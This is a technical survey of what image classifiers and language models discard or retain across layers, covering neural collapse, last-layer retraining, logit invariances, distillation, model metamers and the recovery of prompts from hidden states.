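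Probes on untrained networks did better than the 14.3% expected from guessing. Colour was the easiest property to read, and the probe got it right every time from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Shape came next, then texture. Training a network to name one property made that property easier to read, unless the probe was already perfect, and made the other two harder to read. Probes for those two still beat chance, so networks only partly suppress properties they don't need.

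In AlexNet, the scores for the unneeded properties fell further through the fully connected layers. An ordinary AlexNet probably loses less there, because Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed these layers from 4,096 activations to 29. Global average pooling lowered the scores only slightly in an untrained ResNet-50, which was tested on a second set of images showing large letters made up of small copies of another letter. A probe identified either letter about 25% of the time before the pooling and slightly less often after it, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

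A network can also suppress a property that predicts the label. When colour and shape each fully determined the label, AlexNet relied mostly on colour, and shape became harder to read from its last convolutional layer than before training. The information-bottleneck objective would allow this, since shape adds no information about the label beyond what colour provides.

Another of their experiments fits the theory less well. They gave a small network strings of 32 bits containing an easy feature, which a weighted sum can detect, and a hard one, which requires checking whether bits differ. The network preferred the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard one matched 90% of the time. The hard feature was then difficult to read from the last hidden layer, even with nonlinear probes. However, a linear probe could read individual input bits with about 80%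 accuracy, even when the feature they belonged to was useless for the task.

### Neural collapse

If training continues for long enough, the suppression could become almost total. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens after a network has stopped making errors on its training images, while training goes on reducing the loss. They found four changes at the penultimate layer:

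1. The activations of training images in the same class move towards a single point, their class mean.
2. The class means become equally distant from the overall mean and spread out as widely as possible at equal angles. Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means, measured from the overall mean, approaches −1/(C − 1).
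3. The weights that compute each class's logit line up with that class's mean.
4. The network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

They trained 480 networks of the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families on seven collections of images, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for 300 or 350 passes through the data. To track the first change, they compared the variation within classes with the variation between them:

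Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C.

Σ_W is the covariance of the activations around their class means, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. † marks a pseudoinverse (multiplying by it is the matrix counterpart of division), and Tr adds up the diagonal. With a single activation, the measure is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them, then divided by the number of classes, C. Suppose two images of cats give activations of 1 and 3, and two of dogs give −3 and −1. The variance is 1 within classes and 4 between them, so the measure is 1/4 ÷ 2 = 0.125. If training moves the activations to 1.9, 2.1, −2.1 and −1.9, the measure falls to 0.00125.

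If collapse were complete, all training images of a class would produce the same activations, and a probe could read only the class. With ten equally common classes, that is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per image. No decoder could distinguish two training images of cats in different poses. Under information-bottleneck theory, this is also the optimal representation for a network that predicts every label correctly and with certainty.

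Real networks approach this state without reaching it. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that collapse is a matter of degree and begins before the training errors reach zero. In the example with four images, the measure fell a hundredfold, but all four activations still differ. A probe can undo the shrinking with larger weights.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, showed that the small remaining differences between activations can be informative. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained a network on the five labels until it converged. The activations for each pair seemed to have collapsed, but grouping them by similarity, without using any labels, recovered the original ten classes.

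Moreover, collapse was measured on training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test images, and that in several settings more collapse in training accompanied worse results on new data. Papyan and colleagues' accuracy figures are more favourable. In 18 of their 21 combinations of network and dataset, test accuracy was higher at the end of training than when training error first reached zero, though the median gain was only 0.35 percentage points, and both ResNet and DenseNet got worse on ImageNet.

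Many networks are also trained too briefly to reach neural collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) measured within-class variation in a ResNet-50 on two common datasets, one of bird pictures and one of celebrity portraits. The variation fell in the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly constant, at a level similar to that for held-out images. Neural collapse therefore describes the result of long training and is a poor guide to what an ordinary network's penultimate layer contains for a new image.

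### Retraining only the last layer

The Waterbirds pictures are also useful for finding information that a classifier has but doesn't use. The classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, so a network can do well by detecting water. Its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background is therefore more revealing than its overall accuracy.

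In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, then replaced only its final linear layer with one fitted on a small set in which all four combinations of class and spurious feature were equally common. They did the same for hair colour in CelebA's celebrity portraits, where blond men make up only 1% of the images.

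| Data | Final layer | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | original | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| Waterbirds | retrained | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | original | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| CelebA | retrained | 91.3% | 88.3% |

For example, suppose a toy classifier's penultimate layer has one activation b for the bird and another g for the background, each 1 for water and −1 for land. If the final layer computes b + 3g, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2, and the network misclassifies it as a landbird. If the final layer computes 3b + g instead, the same activations give a score of 3 − 1 = 2, and the network classifies the bird correctly.

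The ResNet-50 had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may be where it learned about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image to classify in the bottom half (a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck). When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the top half and got every mismatched test picture wrong. A linear probe on the last convolutional layer could still identify the digit or clothing in the bottom half with high accuracy. It could distinguish cars from trucks, the hardest pair, well only if the halves sometimes disagreed in training.

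Retraining the last layer is only a partial remedy. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), who also applied the method to medical data, found that it can improve results for the group the classifier handles worst but leaves the classifier susceptible to misleading cues. Retraining also only partly corrects the tendency of ImageNet classifiers to favour texture over shape. When the two conflicted, an ordinary ResNet-50 chose the class that matched the shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images with altered textures, whereas training the whole network on such images gives 81.4%. Some of the shape information was evidently missing from the penultimate layer, or in a form that a linear layer couldn't use.

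### Earlier layers when the data change

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, tested whether earlier layers have more to offer. They froze trained networks, fitted a linear classifier to each layer, and tested it on data that differed from the training data. These are the worst-group accuracies when the classifiers saw only the original training data (MultiCelebA is a harder relative of CelebA):

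| Data | Penultimate layer | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

The gains were much smaller on altered versions of ImageNet, about 0.3 to 2 percentage points. Uselis and Oh also used labelled examples of the changed data to choose the best layer, which gave the earlier layers some advantage.

On Waterbirds, the penultimate layer still held the information about the bird, but a classifier trained on the original data didn't learn to rely on it. When the classifiers could train on plenty of the changed data, they reached 93.9% from the penultimate layer and 94.0% from the layer before it. On other data, the earlier layers kept an advantage even with plenty of examples. In ResNets, it was 16.8 points on coloured digits and 6.3 on MultiCelebA. In vision transformers, the difference was between −0.2 and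 1.3 points.

To explain why late layers transfer badly, Uselis and Oh compared how far each group's test images lie from its training images with how far the training images lie from each other. In the rare groups of CelebA and MultiCelebA, these distances differed most at the penultimate layer. They suggest that the network may have memorized the few training examples in these groups. They also mention neural collapse as a possible reason, but *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* reports no clear collapse on Waterbirds and CelebA, which counts against that explanation for these two datasets.

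### How much of its own input each layer keeps

Probes for single properties can't show how much a layer loses in total, or which layer lost it. Spiridonov and colleagues measured this for every convolution in nine ImageNet networks, apart from those on shortcut connections. A filter reads one patch of its input at a time, so they worked with patches instead of whole pictures. In VGG-16's last block, for example, a patch has 3 × 3 positions in 512 feature maps, or 4,608 numbers, and the layer turns it into 512 activations. They took one patch from each of 40,000 images, fitted a linear decoder to predict the patch from those activations, and tested it on 8,000 other images. Their score, recoverability, is

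R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches).

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the average patch.

Among layers with filters larger than 1 × 1, the first scored about 1.0 and the last only 0.1 to 0.4 in seven of the networks (VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, GoogLeNet, SqueezeNet, AlexNet and DenseNet-121). The drop was smaller in MobileNetV2, from 0.99 to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 the score rose again at the end, from 0.49 to 0.79. Each score is relative to the layer's own input, so a score of 0.3 in the last layer doesn't mean that 30% of the picture survives.

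Depth itself is not the main reason for the decline. Recoverability depends more consistently on effective compression, the number of independent directions needed to account for 98% of the variation in the patches, divided by the number of output activations. Four layers of ResNet-50 make the point well, because each turns 1,152 numbers into 128, a ninefold reduction:

| Layer | Effective compression | Recoverability |
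|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 0.38 |

The second layer's patches vary in only about half as many directions, so 128 activations capture much more of them. The rank correlation between effective compression and recoverability ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 across the networks. Depth correlated even more strongly with recoverability in VGG-16, at −0.97, but did not reliably predict it in ResNet-50 or MobileNetV2, which alternate between narrowing and widening layers. The widening layers had recoverability near 1 wherever they were in the network.

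A high score late in a network can mean that the layer's input contained little information to lose. The last layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.98, against 0.75 for one trained on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. Random filters in the same positions showed almost the same difference, so it came from the patches, not the filters. This may be because the CIFAR-10 activations had begun to cluster around ten class means, so they varied in few directions and were easy to reconstruct.

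Spiridonov and colleagues also used random filters to test the effect of training. They gave trained and random versions of each layer the same patches, in the nine ImageNet networks and four more trained on the CIFAR collections. Averaged over layers, the trained filters recovered less than the random ones in 10 of the 13 networks, but most of the differences were tiny. Three of the ten were smaller than 0.01, which the researchers regard as within the sensitivity of their decoder, and three more barely reached that size. The largest was −0.103, in AlexNet.

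The small averages hide larger effects that partly cancel. Copying single properties of the trained filters onto random ones gave these results:

| Property copied | Effect on recoverability |
|---|---|
| Directions the filters respond to (singular vectors) | higher in 11 of 13 networks |
| Relative strength of those directions (singular values) | lower in all 13 |
| How often each unit is active | lower in all 13 |
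| Learned rescaling of each feature map | lower in 9 of the 10 networks that have it |

In ResNet-50, the first three effects were +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, while the overall difference was −0.003. Training seems to point filters towards directions in which patches vary a lot, which helps reconstruction, but it also amplifies some directions relative to others and switches more units off. No single property explained the difference in every network.

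All these scores are lower bounds, because a linear decoder misses information that takes a nonlinear step to extract. Larger decoders kept improving the reconstruction in layers that compress their input, but in 18 of 20 cases they didn't change whether trained or random filters did better. The measurements also leave out pooling layers, so they don't include the losses from VGG-16's five max-pooling steps.

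Using single patches matters even more for the total loss. A 3 × 3 filter that moves one position at a time reads most positions as part of nine overlapping patches, so neighbouring outputs may supply information that one output lacks. Each output in VGG-16's last block has a ninth as many numbers as the patch it came from, but the whole layer receives and outputs the same total, 100,352. In a ResNet, the shortcut connections also carry information past the layers that lose it.

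## What the classifier discards: linear layer, softmax and final label

After global average pooling, ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations left. The remaining steps, from the linear layer to the label, are simple enough that we can work out exactly which changes to these activations have no effect.

### From 2,048 activations to one label

The linear layer computes the logits v = Wh + b, where h is the list of activations, W is a 1,000 × 2,048 matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. If a change d to the activations satisfies Wd = 0, then h and h + d give the same logits. Wd = 0 is a system of 1,000 equations in 2,048 unknowns, so at least 1,048 independent directions satisfy it. In VGG-16, whose penultimate layer has 4,096 activations, there are at least 3,096 such directions.

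The softmax discards one more direction. Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies every e^(v_k) by e^c, and this factor cancels when the softmax divides by the sum. The 1,000 probabilities therefore depend on only 999 independent differences between logits.

Choosing the class with the highest probability discards far more information. A label from 1,000 classes carries at most log₂ 1000, or 9.97 bits, while the uncompressed input takes up 1.2 million bits.

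For a small example, take a classifier with three activations, for pointed ears, a long snout and fur, and two classes:

- cat logit: 2 × ears + fur;
- dog logit: 2 × snout + fur.

| Ears, snout, fur | Logits (cat, dog) | Probabilities | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 7, 5 | 0.88, 0.12 | cat |
| 3, 2, 1 | 7, 5 | 0.88, 0.12 | cat |
| 2, 1, 0 | 4, 2 | 0.88, 0.12 | cat |
| 3, 1, 1 | 7, 3 | 0.98, 0.02 | cat |

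The first two rows have different activations but the same logits, because raising ears and snout by 1 and lowering fur by 2 cancels out in both sums. In the third row, the missing fur lowers both logits by 3, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities. The fourth row has different probabilities but the same label. The probabilities depend only on the difference between ears and snout, so changing the activations along two of the three independent directions has no effect on them.

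The constant that the softmax ignores can be informative. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) points out that a logit shows the evidence for one class alone, whereas a class's probability can fall either because that evidence is weaker or because another class has become more likely. In the first row, either lowering the cat logit to 5 or raising the dog logit to 7 gives both classes a probability of 0.5. A picture with little evidence for either animal can therefore have the same probabilities as one with strong evidence for both.

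Photographs may hardly vary in some of the 1,048 directions, so discarding these directions doesn't necessarily remove half the information. Two photographs also probably very rarely get identical logits, because their activations would have to differ only in these directions.

In some networks, such as the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the linear layer need not lose any information, because it maps 768 activations to 1,000 logits. But Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that systems often use only the highest probability, as a measure of confidence. Small changes of the activations in 767 of 768 independent directions leave this number practically unchanged.

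### Using the ignored directions

The part of the activations that the linear layer ignores can help to identify images unlike any in the training set. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a score that takes the part of the activations that affects the logits and divides its length by the total length of the activations. In the example, the activations 2, 1, 3 and 3.5, 2.5, 0 both give logits of 7 and 5, but they score 0.94 and 0.82. If most training images score about 0.94, the second image looks unfamiliar, although its logits are ordinary.

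On an ImageNet classifier called BiT, this score ranked a random picture of a texture as less familiar than a random ImageNet picture 95.5% of the time. It did better than every method Wang and colleagues tested that uses only logits or probabilities. It worked less well on close-ups of plants and animals, where resemblance to particular classes matters more, so they combined the logits with a similar measure of unusual activations. Across four collections of unfamiliar images, the combination averaged 90.9%, against 86.6% for the best earlier method.

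However, an image that produces unusual activations isn't always unfamiliar. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) found that classes with few training examples often vary more in the ignored directions than common classes do.

These directions also help with new tasks. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared linear classifiers trained on the penultimate layer of 16 ImageNet networks with ones trained on the logits, using several other image datasets. The penultimate layer gave higher accuracy in nearly every case. But the logits were usually better at predicting which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out, so dropping information can also make a representation more useful.

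The extra information helps less in catching a classifier's mistakes on its own classes. Shin and Kim removed the 512 directions in which the activations vary most and measured how unusual the remainder was for the predicted class. This remainder isn't exactly what the linear layer ignores. Comparing an image with its predicted class rather than with all classes improved error detection by 5.6 percentage points when they used the measure alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with the network's confidence. The confidence evidently already provided most of the benefit. The combined method did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images, but many of the gains were small.

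### What the small probabilities add

A classifier usually gives two pictures with the same label different probabilities for the other classes, and these differences are informative. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) give the example of two handwritten 2s. A network might give the first a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and give the second the reverse. Both are labelled "2", but the small probabilities show that the first looks more like a 3 and the second more like a 7.

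They used this information to train a small network to imitate a large one, a method called distillation. The small network learns from the large network's probabilities instead of only the correct labels. Probabilities as small as 10⁻⁶ have almost no effect on ordinary training, so Hinton and colleagues first divide the logits by a number T, the temperature:

q_k = e^(v_k/T) / Σ e^(v_j/T).

Among the classes 2, 3 and 7, a softmax temperature of 20 changes the probabilities for the first image of a 2 from almost exactly 1, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ to 0.54, 0.27 and 0.19. The order stays the same, but the two smaller probabilities are now large enough to learn from.

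On MNIST, a large network trained with dropout and shifted digits made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network trained on the ordinary labels without either technique made 146 errors, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. The smaller network learned to handle shifted digits without training on any, because the probabilities it matched reflected what the large network had learned from them.

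Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. It still recognized 877 of the 1,010 test 3s. Most of its mistakes came from a constant in the linear layer that made the logit for 3 too low. After they raised this constant, the network recognized 98.6% of the 3s. They chose the correction using the test set, so 98.6% is somewhat optimistic. Still, the network could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities attached to images of other digits.

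The effect also appeared in a speech recognizer. Trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels, the recognizer reached 44.5% accuracy on short slices of sound. Trained on the same 3% with probabilities from a model that had seen all the data, it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% it reached with ordinary labels and all the data.

Distillation shows that the probabilities contain useful information that the label lacks, but it doesn't measure how much of the picture survives. The decoders described earlier are better evidence of that, because they recovered colours and rough positions from AlexNet's logits. Not every small probability is useful. When the small network had only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones, which give very low logits more influence. Hinton and colleagues note that ordinary training barely constrains these logits, so they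 may be noisy.

### Changing a picture without changing its scores

A classifier may ignore differences that matter for the label, as well as the irrelevant ones it should ignore. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* with a modified i-RevNet that is invertible all the way to its output. The output has as many values as the input image, and the network uses 1,000 of them directly as logits and ignores the rest. Its error on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG-19 and 30.4% for ResNet-18.

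They combined the logits from one picture, A, with the ignored outputs from another, B, and ran the network backwards to find the picture that produces this combination. For example, suppose a toy network takes images of four pixels. Its logit is the sum of the pixels, and its ignored outputs are the last three pixels, so subtracting those from the logit recovers the first. If A is 3, 1, 0, 0, its logit is 4, and if B is 0, 1, 1, 1, its logit is 3. Combining A's logit with B's ignored outputs gives the picture 1, 1, 1, 1, which has the same logit as A but takes its last three pixels from B.

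Such a picture always exists because the network is invertible, but it could have looked like noise. In the ImageNet network, the combined pictures looked like B, sometimes with coloured blemishes, but had exactly the same probabilities as A for all 1,000 classes. Jacobsen and colleagues could give almost any picture the class scores of any other.

Jacobsen and colleagues also searched for such pictures for an ordinary ResNet-152, by adjusting images until their logits nearly matched a target. This worked too, but the result is harder to interpret. Compared with A, the adjusted picture shows that the network ignores a complete change of content. Compared with B, it shows that a change people might barely notice gives the picture a different label, which is a well-known weakness of image classifiers. They acknowledge that both descriptions can apply to the same picture.

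Similar tricks can work on the first layer. *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back* (2026) describes a method by Li and Short that replaces the part of an image that doesn't affect the first layer's weighted sums. People can no longer recognize the image, but the network classifies it exactly as before. With VGG-16, the method could probably change little of the image, because the first layer applies 64 filters to patches of only 27 numbers.

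### Training a classifier to ignore less

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which penalizes a network by −log of the probability it gives to the correct class. Once the logits predict the label well, this objective does not reward the use of further evidence. On MNIST, a separate classifier given only the ignored outputs had an error rate of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% from the logits.

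To remedy this, they train this separate classifier alongside the network and reward the network when the classifier fails, which pushes class information into the logits. They also add a loss term that encourages the logits and the ignored outputs to be independent. After this training, the error rate was 0.38% using the logits and 27.7% for a classifier trained on the ignored outputs. Swapping the ignored outputs between pictures now changed the style of a digit but not which digit it was.

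Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that they removed most of the class information from the ignored outputs, but the error rate doesn't support this. A ten-class classifier using those outputs gets 27.7% of digits wrong, while guessing would get about 90% wrong. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to mutual information, the outputs must still contain at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the digit.

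They also tested whether the new objective helps when the data change. In one version of MNIST, the position of a single added pixel gave away the digit during training, and the test images lacked this pixel. In another, each digit had its own background texture during training, and the test images had random textures. All the networks had errors below 0.6% while the clue was reliable. The table gives their errors without it:

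| Network and objective | Pixel removed | Textures randomized |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, ordinary | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The new objective helped considerably, but a 35% error rate on clean digits is still very high. The networks had learned to rely on the clue and ignore much of the digit's shape. This problem matters more in practice than the swapped pictures, because someone has to construct those deliberately, while misleading clues also occur in ordinary data, such as the water behind the waterbirds.

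### Pictures that only a network recognizes

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for differences that people notice but networks discard. In perception research, metamers are physically different things that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a photograph at a chosen layer of a network.

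They made each metamer with the kind of search that Mahendran and Vedaldi used, but left out the image prior because it could have hidden how unnatural the result was. They accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than the activations of random pairs of images matched each other, and if the network gave the metamer and the photograph the same label.

They made metamers of 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bears, clocks and knives. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Participants recognized nearly 90% of the original photographs. For all ten networks in the main experiments, participants' accuracy on the metamers fell with the depth of the matched layer and was close to guessing at the last layers. Many of these metamers looked like noise, yet the networks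 recognized them as well as they recognized the photographs.

Networks that had learned without labels gave similar results, so the labels didn't cause the problem. Reliance on texture didn't cause it either, because training on images with altered textures didn't help. Two speech recognizers had the same problem, in that people could not understand many of the sounds that matched spoken words at the recognizers' late layers.

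Metamers made from one standard network were usually unrecognizable to other networks too. Networks trained for the same task therefore seem to discard different information, much of which the task doesn't require them to discard. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation for convolutional networks. Images that matched several of them at once looked natural and recognizable even at late layers, but images that matched several transformers at once were not recognizable.

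The metamers show that an image can become unrecognizable to people while the network's activations barely change. But as with the searches on AlexNet, the small remaining mismatch in the activations could contain the information people need to recognize the image.

Feather and colleagues tested several remedies:

- Adversarial training adds small changes to the training images, chosen to fool the network, and teaches it to give the correct label anyway. It made metamers from late layers easier to recognize, while random changes of the same size didn't.
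- Removing fine detail before each step that skips positions, much as Zhang's blur does, helped a lot at intermediate layers but little at the last ones.
- Adding a smoothness prior to the search helped less than adversarial training, and it changes the test rather than the network.

None of them made metamers from the last layers as recognizable as photographs. Adversarial training can also make the opposite problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that adversarially trained networks are more likely than ordinary ones to miss small changes that alter the correct label. This is probably because the training teaches them to ignore every change up to a certain size.

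### How positive and negative weights cancel the background

In the linear layer, each class has positive and negative weights. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) examined how the two groups combine. Shu turned each feature map of the last convolutional stage into a picture by passing its activations back through the network's gradients. A few trained settings adjusted contrast and brightness between stages. Multiplying each picture by its weight for a class and adding the results gives a picture for that class.

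The pictures from the positive and negative groups each showed the whole scene, but their sum showed mostly the object. For bird photographs run through ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, the bird accounted for 42.5% of the squared pixel values in each group's picture and 72.2% in the sum. Objects in the test photographs cover roughly 40 to 55% of the area, so neither group's picture alone emphasised the bird.

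Four pixels are enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose the first two belong to the object and the last two to the background:

| Picture | Object | Background | Object's share of squared values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive weights | 4, 1 | 3, 3 | 49% |
| Negative weights | −1, −4 | −3, −3 | 49% |
| Sum | 3, −3 | 0, 0 | 100% |

The background cancels because it is the same in both groups, which leaves only the object. Shu found a similar structure in the real pictures. On average, a single pattern common to all the feature maps accounted for 77% of the squared values for the birds, and 96% for pet photographs in a ResNet-50.

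These pictures, like a deconvnet's, rely on full feature maps and on gradients from the forward pass, which supply details that the pooled activations may lack. They are therefore evidence of how the classifier combines its feature maps, not of what someone could recover from the pooled activations alone.

A test of the network's predictions gives this account some support. Shu ranked the feature maps by how strongly their pictures emphasized the tail of one Birman cat, then removed 70% of the maps and measured the average probability of "Birman" for other photographs of the breed. The average was 0.61 after removing the maps that emphasized the tail most, 0.88 after removing those that emphasized it least, and 0.83 after removing maps at random. However, the cancellation may be specific to convolutional networks, because in a ViT-B/16 the sum did not favour the object more than both groups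 did.

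## Recovering text from a language model's last layer and from pooled embeddings

A language model ends much like an image classifier. A linear layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The counterpart of the classifier's penultimate layer is the last token's hidden state, the activations that the final hidden layer computes for the last token of the prompt. In models that generate text, each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last state can reflect the whole prompt.

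Global pooling also has a counterpart in text search. Many search systems turn each text into a single list of numbers, called a text embedding, often by averaging the states of all its tokens, and then compare the embeddings. Organizations often store embeddings on the assumption that nobody can turn them back into text.

### Why different prompts get different states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the map from prompts to last states is injective with probability one. Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

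- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- The starting weights are random draws from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.
- Every component of the network is real-analytic, which means that near each point it equals a power series.

The last assumption matters most, because a real-analytic function can't be zero over a whole stretch of its inputs unless it is zero everywhere. A very small example is a model with one weight w that reads a number x and outputs f(wx), where the only two prompts are x = 1 and x = 2. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use.

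| Function f | Weights that give both prompts the same output | Chance of drawing one from a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | 0 and about −0.51 | 0 |
| ReLU | every w ≤ 0 | 50% |

GELU isn't injective on numbers, because it dips below zero and comes back up. But two prompts give the same output only at specific values of the weight, which a random draw has probability zero of hitting. With ReLU, half of all weights send both prompts to zero. Max pooling also merges inputs over a whole range of weights. If it pools two positions, the inputs (5, 3) and (5, 2) both give 5w for every positive w.

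The proof applies this reasoning to all the weights of a transformer at once. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their last states is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different last states. For example, one attention head can copy the first token that differs into the last state. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that random weights give any pair the same last state is also zero.

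Training could still move the weights into that set. With a loss of w²/2 and a step size of 1, one step would take every starting weight w to exactly 0, where the prompts collide. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight would be 0.9w, which is 0 only if w was already 0. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the steps their theorem allows never collapse a region of possible weights into a set of zero volume.

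The theorem covers plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, a more complex method. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to smooth methods of this kind, but not to clipped gradients or low-precision updates, which are both common. The smoothness assumption is easier to meet. All 18 model families that Nikolaou and colleagues checked, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, use real-analytic activation functions. A transformer with ReLU may well be injective too, since it has many units and shortcut connections, but this proof doesn't cover that case.

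### Searching for collisions and rebuilding prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code, compared the last states of all 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. For a harder test, they added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, which gave about 343 billion pairs for Gemma-3-1B. Again they found no collisions.

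Another of their tests shows how much irrelevant information a state can keep. They put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the words "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" whatever the passage says, but the last states were all clearly different.

The recovery algorithm SIPIT needs one layer's states for all the tokens in the prompt. The first token's state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces that state. It keeps this token, repeats the search for the second position, and so on. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a prompt of 20 tokens takes at most about a million trials, although there are around 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length.

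SIPIT recovered all 100 such prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small. It took 28 seconds on average because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first, whereas trying them in random order took over an hour. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different gradient search on GPT-2's last layer and recovered up to 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly.

Nikolaou and colleagues use the word "invertible" in their paper's title, but they give no practical way to recover a prompt from the last state alone. They prove that this state determines the prompt and leave the problem of recovering it to future work. Recovery is easier when every state is available, because each one then has to reveal only a single token.

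### Rounding and noise

The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them with a limited number of digits. Llama-3.1-8B's last state has 4,096 activations, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes up to 17 bits. Beyond about 3,860 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible stored states, so some prompts must share a state. But nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so the count doesn't show that any two sensible texts share one.

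Von Strauss proves that states remain distinguishable under any error smaller than half the smallest distance between them. If that distance is 0.620, states that each move by less than 0.31 cannot merge. Spread evenly over 4,096 activations, that is only about 0.005 per activation. Random noise can usually be larger without confusing two prompts, because it rarely points straight from one state to the other.

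He also rounded the states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after the model had computed them. None of his sampled prompts collided at 8 bits per activation, but 1,713 pairs did at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. His rounding steps depend on the largest activation in the layer, so a few extreme values make the steps coarse for the rest, and a better scheme might avoid some collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they rounded the weights to 4 bits instead, but that leaves the states at a finer precision. Onoo and colleagues report that texts, like images, can be recovered from heavily perturbed activations, though they count a text as recovered even if up to 30% of its tokens are wrong.

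### What a decoder gets from one state

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, accepts that different texts nearly always get different states, but asks whether anyone can recover the text from its state with a reasonable amount of computation. He froze small language models and trained a decoder to rebuild the 512 input tokens from only the last token's state. The decoder got 5.0% of the tokens right for a transformer trained to predict the next token and 4.7% for an untrained one. Guessing common tokens everywhere would probably do about as well.

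The decoder got 33.5% right when the transformer had been trained as an autoencoder, and an autoencoder for texts of 256 tokens reached 95.4%, so the size of the state wasn't the only limit. Badger's explanation is that predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, so training doesn't reward a model for keeping the others easy to recover. His models were small and his decoders had a fixed budget, so 5% is a lower bound.

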